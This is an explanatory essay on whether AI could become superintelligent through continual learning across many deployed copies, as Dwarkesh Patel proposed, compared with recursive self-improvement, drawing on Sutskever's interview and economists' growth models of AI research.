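# Intelligence explosion without recursive self-improvement: could AI that is widely deployed and learns on the job become superintelligent?

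## Two routes to superintelligence, and what it means for a model to learn at work

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves faster and faster until it far exceeds human ability. Writers usually call the end point superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) defined superintelligence as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

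AI might become superintelligent by either of two routes. In the older and much better known one, AI systems do AI research and build better AI systems. In the other, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) proposed in an essay on his AI forecasts, AI systems do ordinary jobs across the economy, learn from the work as people do, and pool what they learn.

The older account starts with the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated to 1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought,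 points out that Good's argument implicitly requires this step to repeat. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker.

Chalmers turned the idea into an argument whose premises can be checked. It says that there will be AI as intelligent as a human, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that superintelligence. The explosion happens in the last step, which depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This thesis might not hold. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. There would then be no explosion, because intelligence would never rise more than about 21%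 above its starting level, however many generations followed.

On the deployment route, no AI has to build a better AI, and Patel supposed that the learning algorithm would stay the same. Chalmers had already hinted at this route in his paper. He wrote that if machine learning produces the first human-level AI, people will probably soon be able to get beyond the human level by improving the learning algorithm and extending the learning process. The deployment route relies on extending the learning process from the laboratory into every workplace, rather than on better algorithms, as recursive self-improvement does.

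### How a model gets its skills, and why it then stops learning

The obstacle is that present-day models mostly do not learn from the work they do. The reason lies in how developers make them.

Models like those behind ChatGPT are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

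Post-training then refines the result for use. Developers may train the model further on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward signal, can come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called training against automatic checks the major new stage of that year. Models trained this way on puzzles developed strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

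Then the developer releases the model and freezes its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling the model it did a good job changes nothing in the network. There are decent reasons to freeze the weights. If a model updated on all the feedback it got, hostile users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users could gradually undo its earlier training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also warned that safety tests run before release may no longer be valid if the model keeps changing afterwards.

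Chat products seem to remember their users because they save text from earlier chats in a separate database and put some of it back in front of the model later. The model can take in a lot of text at once. Transformer puts the capacity of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro at roughly 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels. But notes leave things out. Patel reported that Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool that compresses a long session into a summary, would often undo an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

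### A bookkeeper as the example

Suppose a small building firm uses a model as its bookkeeper. The firm's timber supplier adds a refundable pallet deposit to every invoice. The model records the deposit as a cost, and the owner points out the mistake.

The model will probably book the deposit correctly for the rest of that session. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples and instructions in the text it is given, with no change to its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. One correction may be enough, but the lesson is lost when the session ends unless somebody saved a note. Accumulating notes can also cause problems. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes how an earlier task can make a model worse at a later one when both share a prompt.

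Online learning means updating a model from new experience as it arrives. The owner's correction would change the model's weights that afternoon, and the next day's session would start from the new weights. The alternative is to collect a year of invoices and train on them all at once.

The number of invoices the model must get wrong before it learns from the mistake depends on its sample efficiency, meaning how little experience it needs to acquire a skill. Learning from little experience is harder in real work than in laboratory training. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLaaS* that some popular training methods have the model try the same task several times and compare the attempts. At work, the model handles each invoice only once. The firm cannot go back and send the supplier a different payment to see what would have happened, and a simulated firm realistic enough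 to practise on may cost too much to build. The model therefore has to learn what it can from a single attempt.

In a comment on Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI safety, gave two reasons why reinforcement learning works worse for current AI than learning on the job does for people. Models have poor sample efficiency, and they are bad at reliably judging whether they did something well. Greenblatt thought both were differences of degree, and that both were improving. He also estimated roughly that a human lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3×10²³ computing operations, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. If an AI could learn as efficiently as the best humans while using no more computation than the brain, he argued, it would become vastly superhuman almost at once. Nobody has a good figure for the brain's computation, so the figure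 of 3,000 is very uncertain. The gap is so wide that the conclusion would hold even if the figure were well off, but only if human-like learning can be done with as little computation as Greenblatt's condition requires.

Now suppose the model does retain the lesson, along with a few hundred others about timber, but at the end of the month it gets the payroll wrong, which it used to do well. The same weights held both skills, and training on invoices overwrote the payroll skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. It also happens in large language models, and Fallah and colleagues cite work in which bigger models forgot more.

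Continual learning is learning that goes on after release and lasts from one session to the next without destroying earlier skills. Ideally, the old skills also help with the new ones. Online learning means updating after each new piece of experience, whether or not earlier skills survive. An AI bookkeeper that updates after every invoice but forgets how to do payroll is learning online but not continually. Continual learning can also happen in batches, such as an update every Sunday night, as long as the bookkeeper can still do payroll afterward. The deployment route requires continual learning, while updating on the spot mostly makes it faster. According to a commenter on Patel's essay who worked on AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, developers in the scenario start with weekly batches, move to daily ones, and add more and more data from real jobs.

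Sources differ on how far off this is. Developers can update a model by continuing to train it on new material mixed with some of the old data. *Transformer* states that they must retrain it on everything it already learned plus the new material, but this is too strong, as a reader objected in the comments, and the same article describes mixing old and new data as a workaround in current use. Another workaround freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, which takes little compute but works poorly for large new skills. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, asks for much more than either. He wants a learner that gathers its own training data from its experience, works out what problem it is trying to solve, and learns the solution without overwriting old memories. According to *Transformer*, nobody has demonstrated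 this yet.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks the search is a distraction, and that larger systems will develop something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. He could be right even if no model ever changes its weights on the job. If an AI bookkeeper with excellent notes keeps improving for years and never forgets how to do the payroll, it does not matter to the building firm whether the learning is stored in the notes or the weights.

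### Transformation, breadth and acceleration

People who discuss AI workers that learn on the job tend to conflate three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false: that AI will transform the economy, that one system will have the skills of every occupation, and that AI ability will grow at an accelerating rate.

Economic transformation is the outcome that requires the least capable AI. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours argues that AI workers could change society drastically over five to 20 years even without superintelligence. One of its examples comes from the research group Epoch AI. In a standard economic model, total output would grow by 30% a year if a general-purpose robot cost less than $10,000, because firms could add workers as easily as they add machines. Output would then double about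 every two years and eight months. The growth rate would stay at 30% unless the robots also contributed to innovation, and the robots themselves wouldn't become more intelligent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further, expecting a transformational impact even from models stuck near current levels with no continual learning. Patel disagrees, and their dispute is as much about economics as about AI.

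Breadth here means the range of a single system. One model might keep books, draft contracts and plan hospital rotas as well as people who are good at those jobs. No human has ever had such a range. But if the model is only good at each job, it does not far exceed the best humans at any of them, so it falls short of superintelligence as defined above. 80,000 Hours allows a looser sense, in which AIs about as clever as people count as superintelligent because they think faster, copy themselves at will and share whatever one copy learns. Breadth might also make a system better in individual fields, if knowing both chemistry and patent law, for example, let it see things that no specialist sees. That is a further claim, and it would need separate evidence.

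Acceleration is the only one of these claims that describes an explosion in the strict sense, but the word is ambiguous because growth can be measured in absolute or relative terms. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) draws this distinction in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Going from 1 to 2 to 3 is steady absolute growth, while going from 1 to 2 to 4 is steady relative growth, also called exponential growth. Exponential growth can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years; with a doubling every two years, it takes 20. Some writers, including Chalmers, have used exponential growth to model an intelligence explosion, but most mean something faster, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising and each doubling takes less time than the last. In an example that Chalmers quotes, AI designers double their own computing speed after two years, then after one year,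 six months and three months. If the intervals keep halving, their total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are.

Growth like that also has to continue. World population grew at an increasing rate for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad uses this example to argue against extrapolating from steep growth, and the argument applies equally to both routes.

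The deployment route has no obvious source of acceleration. In Good's argument, progress accelerates because the ability that improves is also the one that makes the improvements. Chalmers calls this a self-amplifying capacity and notes that many or most of the abilities people care about are not self-amplifying, so they would explode only if they rose along with one that is. Bookkeeping looks like one of these ordinary abilities, since a model that gets better at keeping books does not obviously get better at learning to keep them. A feedback loop would have to run through something outside the skill, most naturally demand. A better bookkeeper gets more work, and the added experience makes it better still. Whether such a loop speeds up or settles down is an empirical question. A larger workforce is also not necessarily a more able one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* criticises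 some models of the rival route on this point, because they track how many AI workers a stock of chips can run and so describe what the paper calls a labour explosion.

| | AI does the AI research | AI learns from deployed work |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | The design and training of each new model | The skills of one model, with the learning algorithm unchanged |
| What feeds back into what | Better AI does better research, which produces better AI | Better AI gets more work, which brings more experience, which makes the AI better |
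| Where it happens | In the data centres of a few AI companies | In workplaces across the economy |
| What could limit it | Good ideas get harder to find; experiments and training runs take time and chips | Forgetting, poor sample efficiency, unreliable reward signals, trouble merging what copies learn, slow adoption by firms |

Revenue links the two columns because AI companies spend it on chips, and more chips mean both more copies at work and more computing power for training. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading companies' computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. That loop could run even if no copy learned on the job, so fast growth in AI revenue is weak evidence for the deployment route.

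AI research is also a job, so a model that learned every job would learn to do it and could then start on Good's route. Patel rules this out by assuming that the algorithm stays fixed. In practice, a company with such a model would have a strong reason to use it to develop the next one.

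## The proposal by Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever's answer

The deployment route first appeared in Patel's essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, published on 2 June 2025, which is mostly about why AI will take longer than people think. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do almost any desk job. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, and he rated them 5 out of 10 at simple tasks such as tidying a transcript. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and adjusting, which the models could not do. Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

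The same reasoning made him optimistic about the following decades. If learning on the job is the missing ability, a model that has it will be worth far more than any earlier one, and its copies will be able to share what they learn. Patel had written about sharing in an earlier essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*. He argued that people think too much about how clever each AI will be and overlook that, because it is digital, its owner can copy it and merge it with others. He assumed in that essay that AIs could already do nearly anything a human can. In June he added an account of how they might develop those abilities.

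### The argument and what it needs

Patel made the argument in a few sentences. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. An AI learns on the job as well as a person does.
2. Many copies of it work at the same time, in different jobs.
3. The copies can merge what they learn, as human minds cannot.
4. One model therefore learns every job, and might "functionally" become a superintelligence quite rapidly, with no further algorithmic progress.

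Learning as well as a person is a demanding condition. Patel's test was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as deeply as a human editor would, and AI that can do the same in any other white-collar job. He would bet at even odds on that by 2032. A later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), explains why he set such a demanding test. It describes a dinner with a biologist whose work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and it isn't worth building a separate training pipeline for every small task in every laboratory. A new human colleague can learn such a task from an explanation.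 An AI would have to do the same without using much computing power, or, as Greenblatt warned, the explosion might not be so rapid.

Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the AI has to learn like a person. Patel had argued that nobody could learn the saxophone from a previous student's notes. In his reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz asked whether that was so certain if the notes could run to millions of words and the student could also write programs and call on other copies of themselves for help. He thought a team could fix many of the problems Patel described with curated examples and better tools. He also pointed out how much employers and schools already spend on training people, some of whom aren't profitable for years. Few firms yet make that kind of investment in an AI worker. He would bet against Patel on 2032 because he expects such learning sooner. If he is right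 that notes and tools can be enough, pooling what AI workers learn also gets easier, because a developer can copy the notes and tools between them without merging weights.

The copies can do different jobs only if employers take them on and let the developer learn from what the copies encounter at work. The 2032 bet also covers only white-collar work, while the conclusion covers "every single job in the world". Patel's later remarks on robots would close that gap. People learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so in his view the hardware is mostly good enough and a human-like learner would largely solve robotics. If he is wrong about that, the model would learn desk jobs but not physical jobs such as plumbing.

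Merging what the copies learn requires a technical method, and the lessons must also be useful to other copies. The building firm's AI bookkeeper might learn that one timber supplier charges a pallet deposit, which helps only that supplier's customers. It might also learn how to spot a refundable deposit, which helps bookkeepers everywhere. Only the general lesson makes the pooled model much better at bookkeeping. Patel himself insists that people underrate how much of most jobs consists of skills specific to one company. The larger that share is, the less of what each copy learns will help the others.

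Patel expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once continual learning worked. That would be one large jump, which needn't lead to accelerating growth.

### Sutskever's superintelligent 15-year-old

Patel put the idea to Ilya Sutskever in an interview released on 25 November 2025. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by then. He already agreed with Patel about continual learning. Sutskever said the term AGI overshoots because even humans don't meet that standard. He said people start with a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and learn as they go.

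Sutskever imagined releasing "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who doesn't know very much and is sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would involve some trial and error. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel asked whether he meant that a superintelligence would be a mind that can learn every job, rather than a finished mind that already knows them all, and Sutskever said yes.

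Sutskever's answer changes the meaning of superintelligence. In Patel's argument, the model becomes superintelligent by working and pooling what its copies learn. Sutskever's 15-year-old is already superintelligent when it is released because it learns so well, even though any competent doctor still knows more medicine. Judged by what it can do, it would become superintelligent only later, if at all.

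Patel then said that the learner might become as good as Sutskever at AI research and start improving itself. Even if it didn't, he said, its copies might learn all the jobs in the economy at once and combine what they knew. He asked whether Sutskever expected "some sort of intelligence explosion from broad deployment".

Sutskever answered a question about the economy. He thought rapid growth was likely, and very rapid growth possible for some time. He argued that an AI that learns quickly would be a very efficient worker, so there would be strong pressure to deploy it unless regulation prevented it. But the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds, and he expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster. He thought the pace of growth was hard to predict.

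That is a prediction of economic transformation, and it leaves open whether the pooled model would keep getting more able, which is what Patel had asked. Patel then pointed out that a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure capturing all of a star's energy, would also count as a lot of economic growth. In response, Sutskever explained why he had come to favour releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it does. He shares Patel's picture of an AI that learns at work, but in the interview he doesn't endorse a deployment-driven explosion.

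Sutskever's answer also isn't much evidence that such a learner is close. He thinks it is possible because humans are possible. He said he had ideas about the underlying principle but could not discuss them openly. He called the thing that matters "It", and said "we don't know how to build" it. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a human, and becomes superhuman as a result, is 5 to 20 years away. That range is wide, and Sutskever heads a company that investors have funded to build the system.

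### Patel's own qualifications

A week after the interview, on 2 December 2025, Patel published the essay with the macrophage story. In it he called continual learning the main driver of further improvement once AGI exists, and complained that other accounts of an AI takeoff neglect it. He also passed on Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents could do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. The agents could be specialists, each with a shared core of reasoning ability plus the knowledge for one job.

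But Patel now expected all this to come in steps. He compared it to in-context learning, which developers are still improving years after GPT-3. He predicted that AI companies would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, which means between about 2030 and 2035. That range includes his earlier bet of 2032. In June he had already expected a "broken early version" to come first.

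He also expected diminishing returns from deploying more copies. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand would learn less. He asked whether consulting is really so varied that the millionth copy would see something very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suspected that the gains would follow a power law in the number of copies, so each similar improvement would require multiplying the workforce again.

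A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site accepted this for consulting but not for AI research or physical work. Many jobs have long tails, meaning many situations that are each very rare, and the commenter thought that even the billionth copy of a researcher would see important things that none of the others had, though neither side offered data.

Suppose a problem comes up once in every million weeks of work. Somebody who works 50 weeks a year for 40 years has about a 0.2% chance of ever meeting it, while a million copies of a model will meet it about once a week. Pooling what the copies learn could therefore teach the model things that almost no individual ever learns. But the lesson is also useful only once in every million weeks of work, so returns can diminish even when the supply of new situations never runs out. Rare lessons are worth much more when a single mistake does great harm,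 or when a discovery is useful to everybody, as it often is in research.

They may also determine whether an employer can do without people. The reader argued that an AI able to do all of an AI researcher's job is worth far more than one that does 90% or 99% of it, because the less complete AI still needs a human beside it. If so, the last lessons could be both the slowest to learn and the most valuable. This is compatible with Patel's power law, but it means that one can't infer the economic effect directly from the rate of learning.

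### Would one company run away with the lead?

If experience makes a model better, the company that builds the first good learner might stay ahead permanently. Patel raised this possibility in the November interview, and Sutskever disagreed. He expected rivals to catch up, as they have after earlier advances, and then to specialise. Once one company's AI had used a great deal of computing power and experience to become superb at litigation, for example, another company would see how much that took and choose a different field. Patel objected that a company with a human-like learner could put a copy into every job. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said he had a strong intuition that things would go differently.

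By the December essay, Patel also predicted that no company would gain a runaway lead. He wrote that if a complete solution dropped out of nowhere, it would be "game set match", but he expected one company to make some initial progress and the others to work out how. He noted that people had expected user engagement and synthetic data to create self-reinforcing leads, yet the top three companies still changed places every month or so. He wasn't sure why, and suggested staff poaching, rumours or reverse engineering. The reader with the long-tail objection wondered whether this pattern would hold once AIs were as good at research as the median human AI researcher.

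In August 2026 Patel put much more weight on being ahead, writing in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that "the returns to being ahead will accelerate" once deployment becomes part of training. The best model gets more users, harder work and more feedback, so demand creates the feedback loop that was missing from his June argument. Continual learning would also push companies to release their best models early. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June, which under continual learning would have meant giving up four months of experience from public use.

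Customers would also find it harder to leave. Patel compared changing AI provider to firing an employee who has months of knowledge about the organisation and training a replacement from scratch. Businesses would anticipate this, but he expected AI companies to subsidise those that let models train on their work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those that refused.

The December and August predictions are only partly compatible, and Patel doesn't discuss the difference. They are compatible on techniques, since mostly know-how leaks between companies. A rival can find out how a model learns from a million work sessions and still not have the sessions. So the company with the most customers could have a lasting advantage even if nobody keeps the method secret for long. Switching costs would also help the second- and third-placed companies keep their customers, so market positions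 would change slowly, but one company wouldn't necessarily take the whole market.

Accelerating returns are harder to reconcile with the power law. If the millionth consultant adds almost nothing, a company with two million of them knows little more than a company with one million. Its lead may last, but more experience alone won't widen it. For the lead to grow, customers would have to respond so strongly to small differences in quality that the best model got most of the difficult work, from which it still has a lot to learn. That could happen, but Patel gives no figures for how strongly customers respond or how quickly the returns fall, and without them the August prediction is a plausible guess about the market.

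### Does having every skill make a model superintelligent?

An obvious objection to Patel's conclusion is that he describes breadth and calls it superintelligence, and that the word "functionally" obscures the difference. In the interview he spoke of copies picking up the skills "that any human could pick up", all at the same time, which needn't make the model better than the best person at any one job.

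Patel's own view of the labour market strengthens the objection. In December he argued that the top people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, which is why Mark Zuckerberg was willing to value leading AI researchers at billions of dollars. Anyone who compares a model with the median worker will therefore overestimate what it can contribute. The same would be true of a model that was only average at every job. He thought the effects might become explosive when models matched the top performers.

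Patel's best answer is that pooling the copies' experience also adds depth. A thousand copies that keep books for a year accumulate a thousand years of bookkeeping experience, and no human has more than about fifty. If skill keeps rising with experience, the pooled model will pass the best human in that occupation, and it can do the same in others. But Patel also expects diminishing returns. If most of the learning is over after the first few thousand copies, the model might level off near the standard of a very experienced consultant. If learning does level off that quickly, experience alone can produce superintelligence only if the plateau is far above the best people.

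Where it flattens probably depends on what the copies learn from. A copy that learns only from a human supervisor's corrections will struggle to get far beyond that supervisor. A copy that learns from results, such as whether the client's costs fell, isn't limited in this way, but such results are slow to arrive and hard to interpret.

Variety among the copies could also matter. When Patel asked what a million copies of Sutskever would achieve in research, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because "you want people who think differently". Patel predicted in August that AIs would become more varied as they learned from different experience. But pooling everybody's lessons and giving the result to every copy makes the copies more alike. Millidge's specialised agents would be one way to keep some of the variety, but each copy would no longer know everything the others know.

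### Can the routes stay separate?

A model that learns every job will learn AI research, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, expected AI to take over AI research before it could learn on the job. In a comment on the June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he wrote that his only serious disagreement with Patel was about when online learning would arrive. Patel gave it a 50% chance by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave it the same chance by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected AI to become a superhuman programmer in early 2028, roughly when Patel thought it might handle a small business's taxes from start to finish. He thought superhuman programmers would speed up research on algorithms, then AI would take over the research entirely, and an innovation that seemed likely to come in 2032 would arrive later in 2028.

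On this view, learning on the job is one result of recursive self-improvement. Greenblatt also expected fully automated AI research before any AI could match the best humans at learning from little experience. Mowshowitz quoted Kokotajlo's comment when he warned that if AI can do taxes in 2028, then 2029 and 2030 "look pretty weird".

Patel answered this line of thought in December. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without the basic learning abilities of a child would solve a problem that humans had worked on for most of a century. He added that AI companies were paying to teach their models Excel and web browsing, which would be a strange use of money if they expected to automate research soon and have the resulting AI solve the remaining problems. The point about companies is weak, because they have customers who want help with Excel now and can pay for that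 training while also pursuing automated research. The point about learning is better, but it assumes that finding a learning algorithm requires the same kind of learning that the algorithm is meant to provide. A system that is very good at programming and running experiments might find one without being able to learn that way itself.

The two routes are unlikely to stay separate for long, whichever comes first. Kokotajlo expects automated AI research to produce the AI that learns on the job, while Patel expects the learner to come first, after which it could do AI research itself. The routes would stay separate only if AI research were unusually hard to learn, if more research stopped yielding better algorithms, or if companies or governments kept copies of the learner from doing AI research.

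This doesn't refute Patel's argument, because he meant that pooled experience would be enough even with "no further algorithmic progress", not that such progress would stop. But it makes his claim hard to test by observation. If a widely deployed model improves very quickly while its developer's AI systems are also rewriting the training methods, we can't tell from the improvement alone how much came from what the model learned on the job.

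## The rival route, in which AI does the AI research

Patel made his case in prose, but economists have studied recursive self-improvement formally. They have specified the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating, and have tried to estimate from data whether those conditions hold.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems take over the work of researchers and engineers at companies such as OpenAI. They find better training algorithms, improve post-training and write synthetic data to train the next model, which then does all this work better. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at semiconductor firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and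 robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories, and so make more chips.

Each loop has a delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, although fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. A new chip technology takes many months to reach factories and produce a useful stock of chips, and a new factory takes years to build. Forethought also expects AI companies to automate software research first, because it is entirely digital and they know their own workflows. Chip production would come last, since it needs advanced robots. A later explosion would therefore include the earlier loops.

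| Type of explosion | Loops it needs | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months, to make new chips | About 75% | About 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | All three | Years, to build factories | About 90% | About 10²³-fold, with energy captured on Earth |

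Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better software, so halving the operations a program needs for the same result doubles effective compute. Forethought calls its numbers very rough, and its odds don't account for regulation or war. The full-stack explosion would be the slowest to start, but it gets the best odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, even without improvements to their design.

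None of the loops includes learning from deployment. In the software loop that Forethought describes, improvements come from an AI company's research staff and don't depend on what an AI bookkeeper learns at a building firm. Those lessons could still count as software under Forethought's definition, which covers any improvement other than more compute.

The software loop could still produce the learner that Patel's route needs. Forethought assumes that training the first AI as capable as a top human takes 10²⁹ computing operations, compared with about 10²⁴ for a person's learning. That gap accounts for about five of the 12 factors of ten in the table's first row. If AIs doing the research closed it, they would produce something close to the brain-efficient learner that Greenblatt had in mind.

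### The growth equation

Most models of the software loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, for example how much work an AI can do with a given amount of computing, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

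The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put it lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If β were zero, a fixed research team would improve the software by the same percentage every year. The higher β is, the faster that percentage falls.

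While the researchers are human, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software itself:

L = C · A

C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The workforce could be very large from the start. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. That would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI of expert ability would cost no more to run than current AIs.

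Putting C · A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

A software explosion by definition uses a roughly fixed stock of chips, so C stays constant and only A changes. The growth exponent is the power of A, 1+λ−β. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer.

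Many writers report the returns ratio λ/β instead of the growth exponent. The ratio is above 1 exactly when the growth exponent is, but the two numbers otherwise differ. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the growth exponent, while Chan and colleagues use the same letter for the returns ratio.

Suppose that λ is 0.6, that ideas get harder to find at either of two rates, and that software quality takes six months to double the first time:

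| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent (1+λ−β) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Returns ratio (λ/β) | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 7% shorter | 15% longer |
| Time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain | 3 years 9 months | 10 years |

At a steady six months per doubling, the thousandfold gain would take five years. With a growth exponent of 1.1, progress accelerates, but after all ten doublings the software is improving only twice as fast, in percentage terms, as at the start. If the exponent is 0.8, progress slows and there is no explosion, but the software still gets a thousand times better in a decade.

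The returns ratio shows whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ were 1.2 and β were 1, the ratio would still be 1.2, but the growth exponent would also be 1.2, and each doubling would take 13% less time than the last, instead of 7% less.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

The returns ratio is easier to estimate than either exponent. If software has improved by a steady percentage each year while research labour grew by a steady percentage, the extra labour must have just made up for ideas getting harder to find. In the equation, the ratio then equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour. If software efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, the ratio would be 1.5.

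*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) makes this estimate for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research labour. Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval stays above 1 only for language models, where it runs from about 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38, so the data are compatible with progress that slows instead of accelerating. Forethought reports a similar central figure of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting for kinds of progress other than efficiency. It concludes that a software explosion is about as likely to accelerate as not.

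Papers are a poor measure of research labour. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on "residual connections", an idea heavily inspired by computer vision. A count of language papers leaves that work out. If research in the omitted fields and in universities grew more slowly than the work Ho and Whitfill counted, the true ratio would be higher than their estimate. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

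Chan and colleagues worked out what these estimates would imply if AI did all the research. They averaged the central figures for the three fields and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which would make each doubling take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from recent estimates that software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, they found that progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

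A λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than twice as fast, whereas the model's usual justification is that researchers get in one another's way. Lowering λ to 1 and keeping the same returns ratio would delay the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to only about 23. A bigger weakness of the 17-month estimate is that Chan and colleagues ignored any limits from compute or data and assumed that the returns ratio stays constant.

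Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a more cautious simulation that also keeps compute constant. It puts AI progress, averaged over one year, at easily more than three times the recent pace and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works. Forethought warns against trusting the exact numbers.

### The objection that experiments need compute

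Much of AI research is testing ideas, which requires chips. A company with 20 million AI researchers but no more chips than before might just have a very long queue for experiments. The growth equation doesn't account for this limit, because labour is its only input to research.

In a simple adjustment for compute, Ho and Whitfill estimated that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and one-third on people, and weighted the two inputs by these shares. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding compute for experiments would then raise total research input by only about 26%. This cuts the returns ratio to a third of its value, so their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

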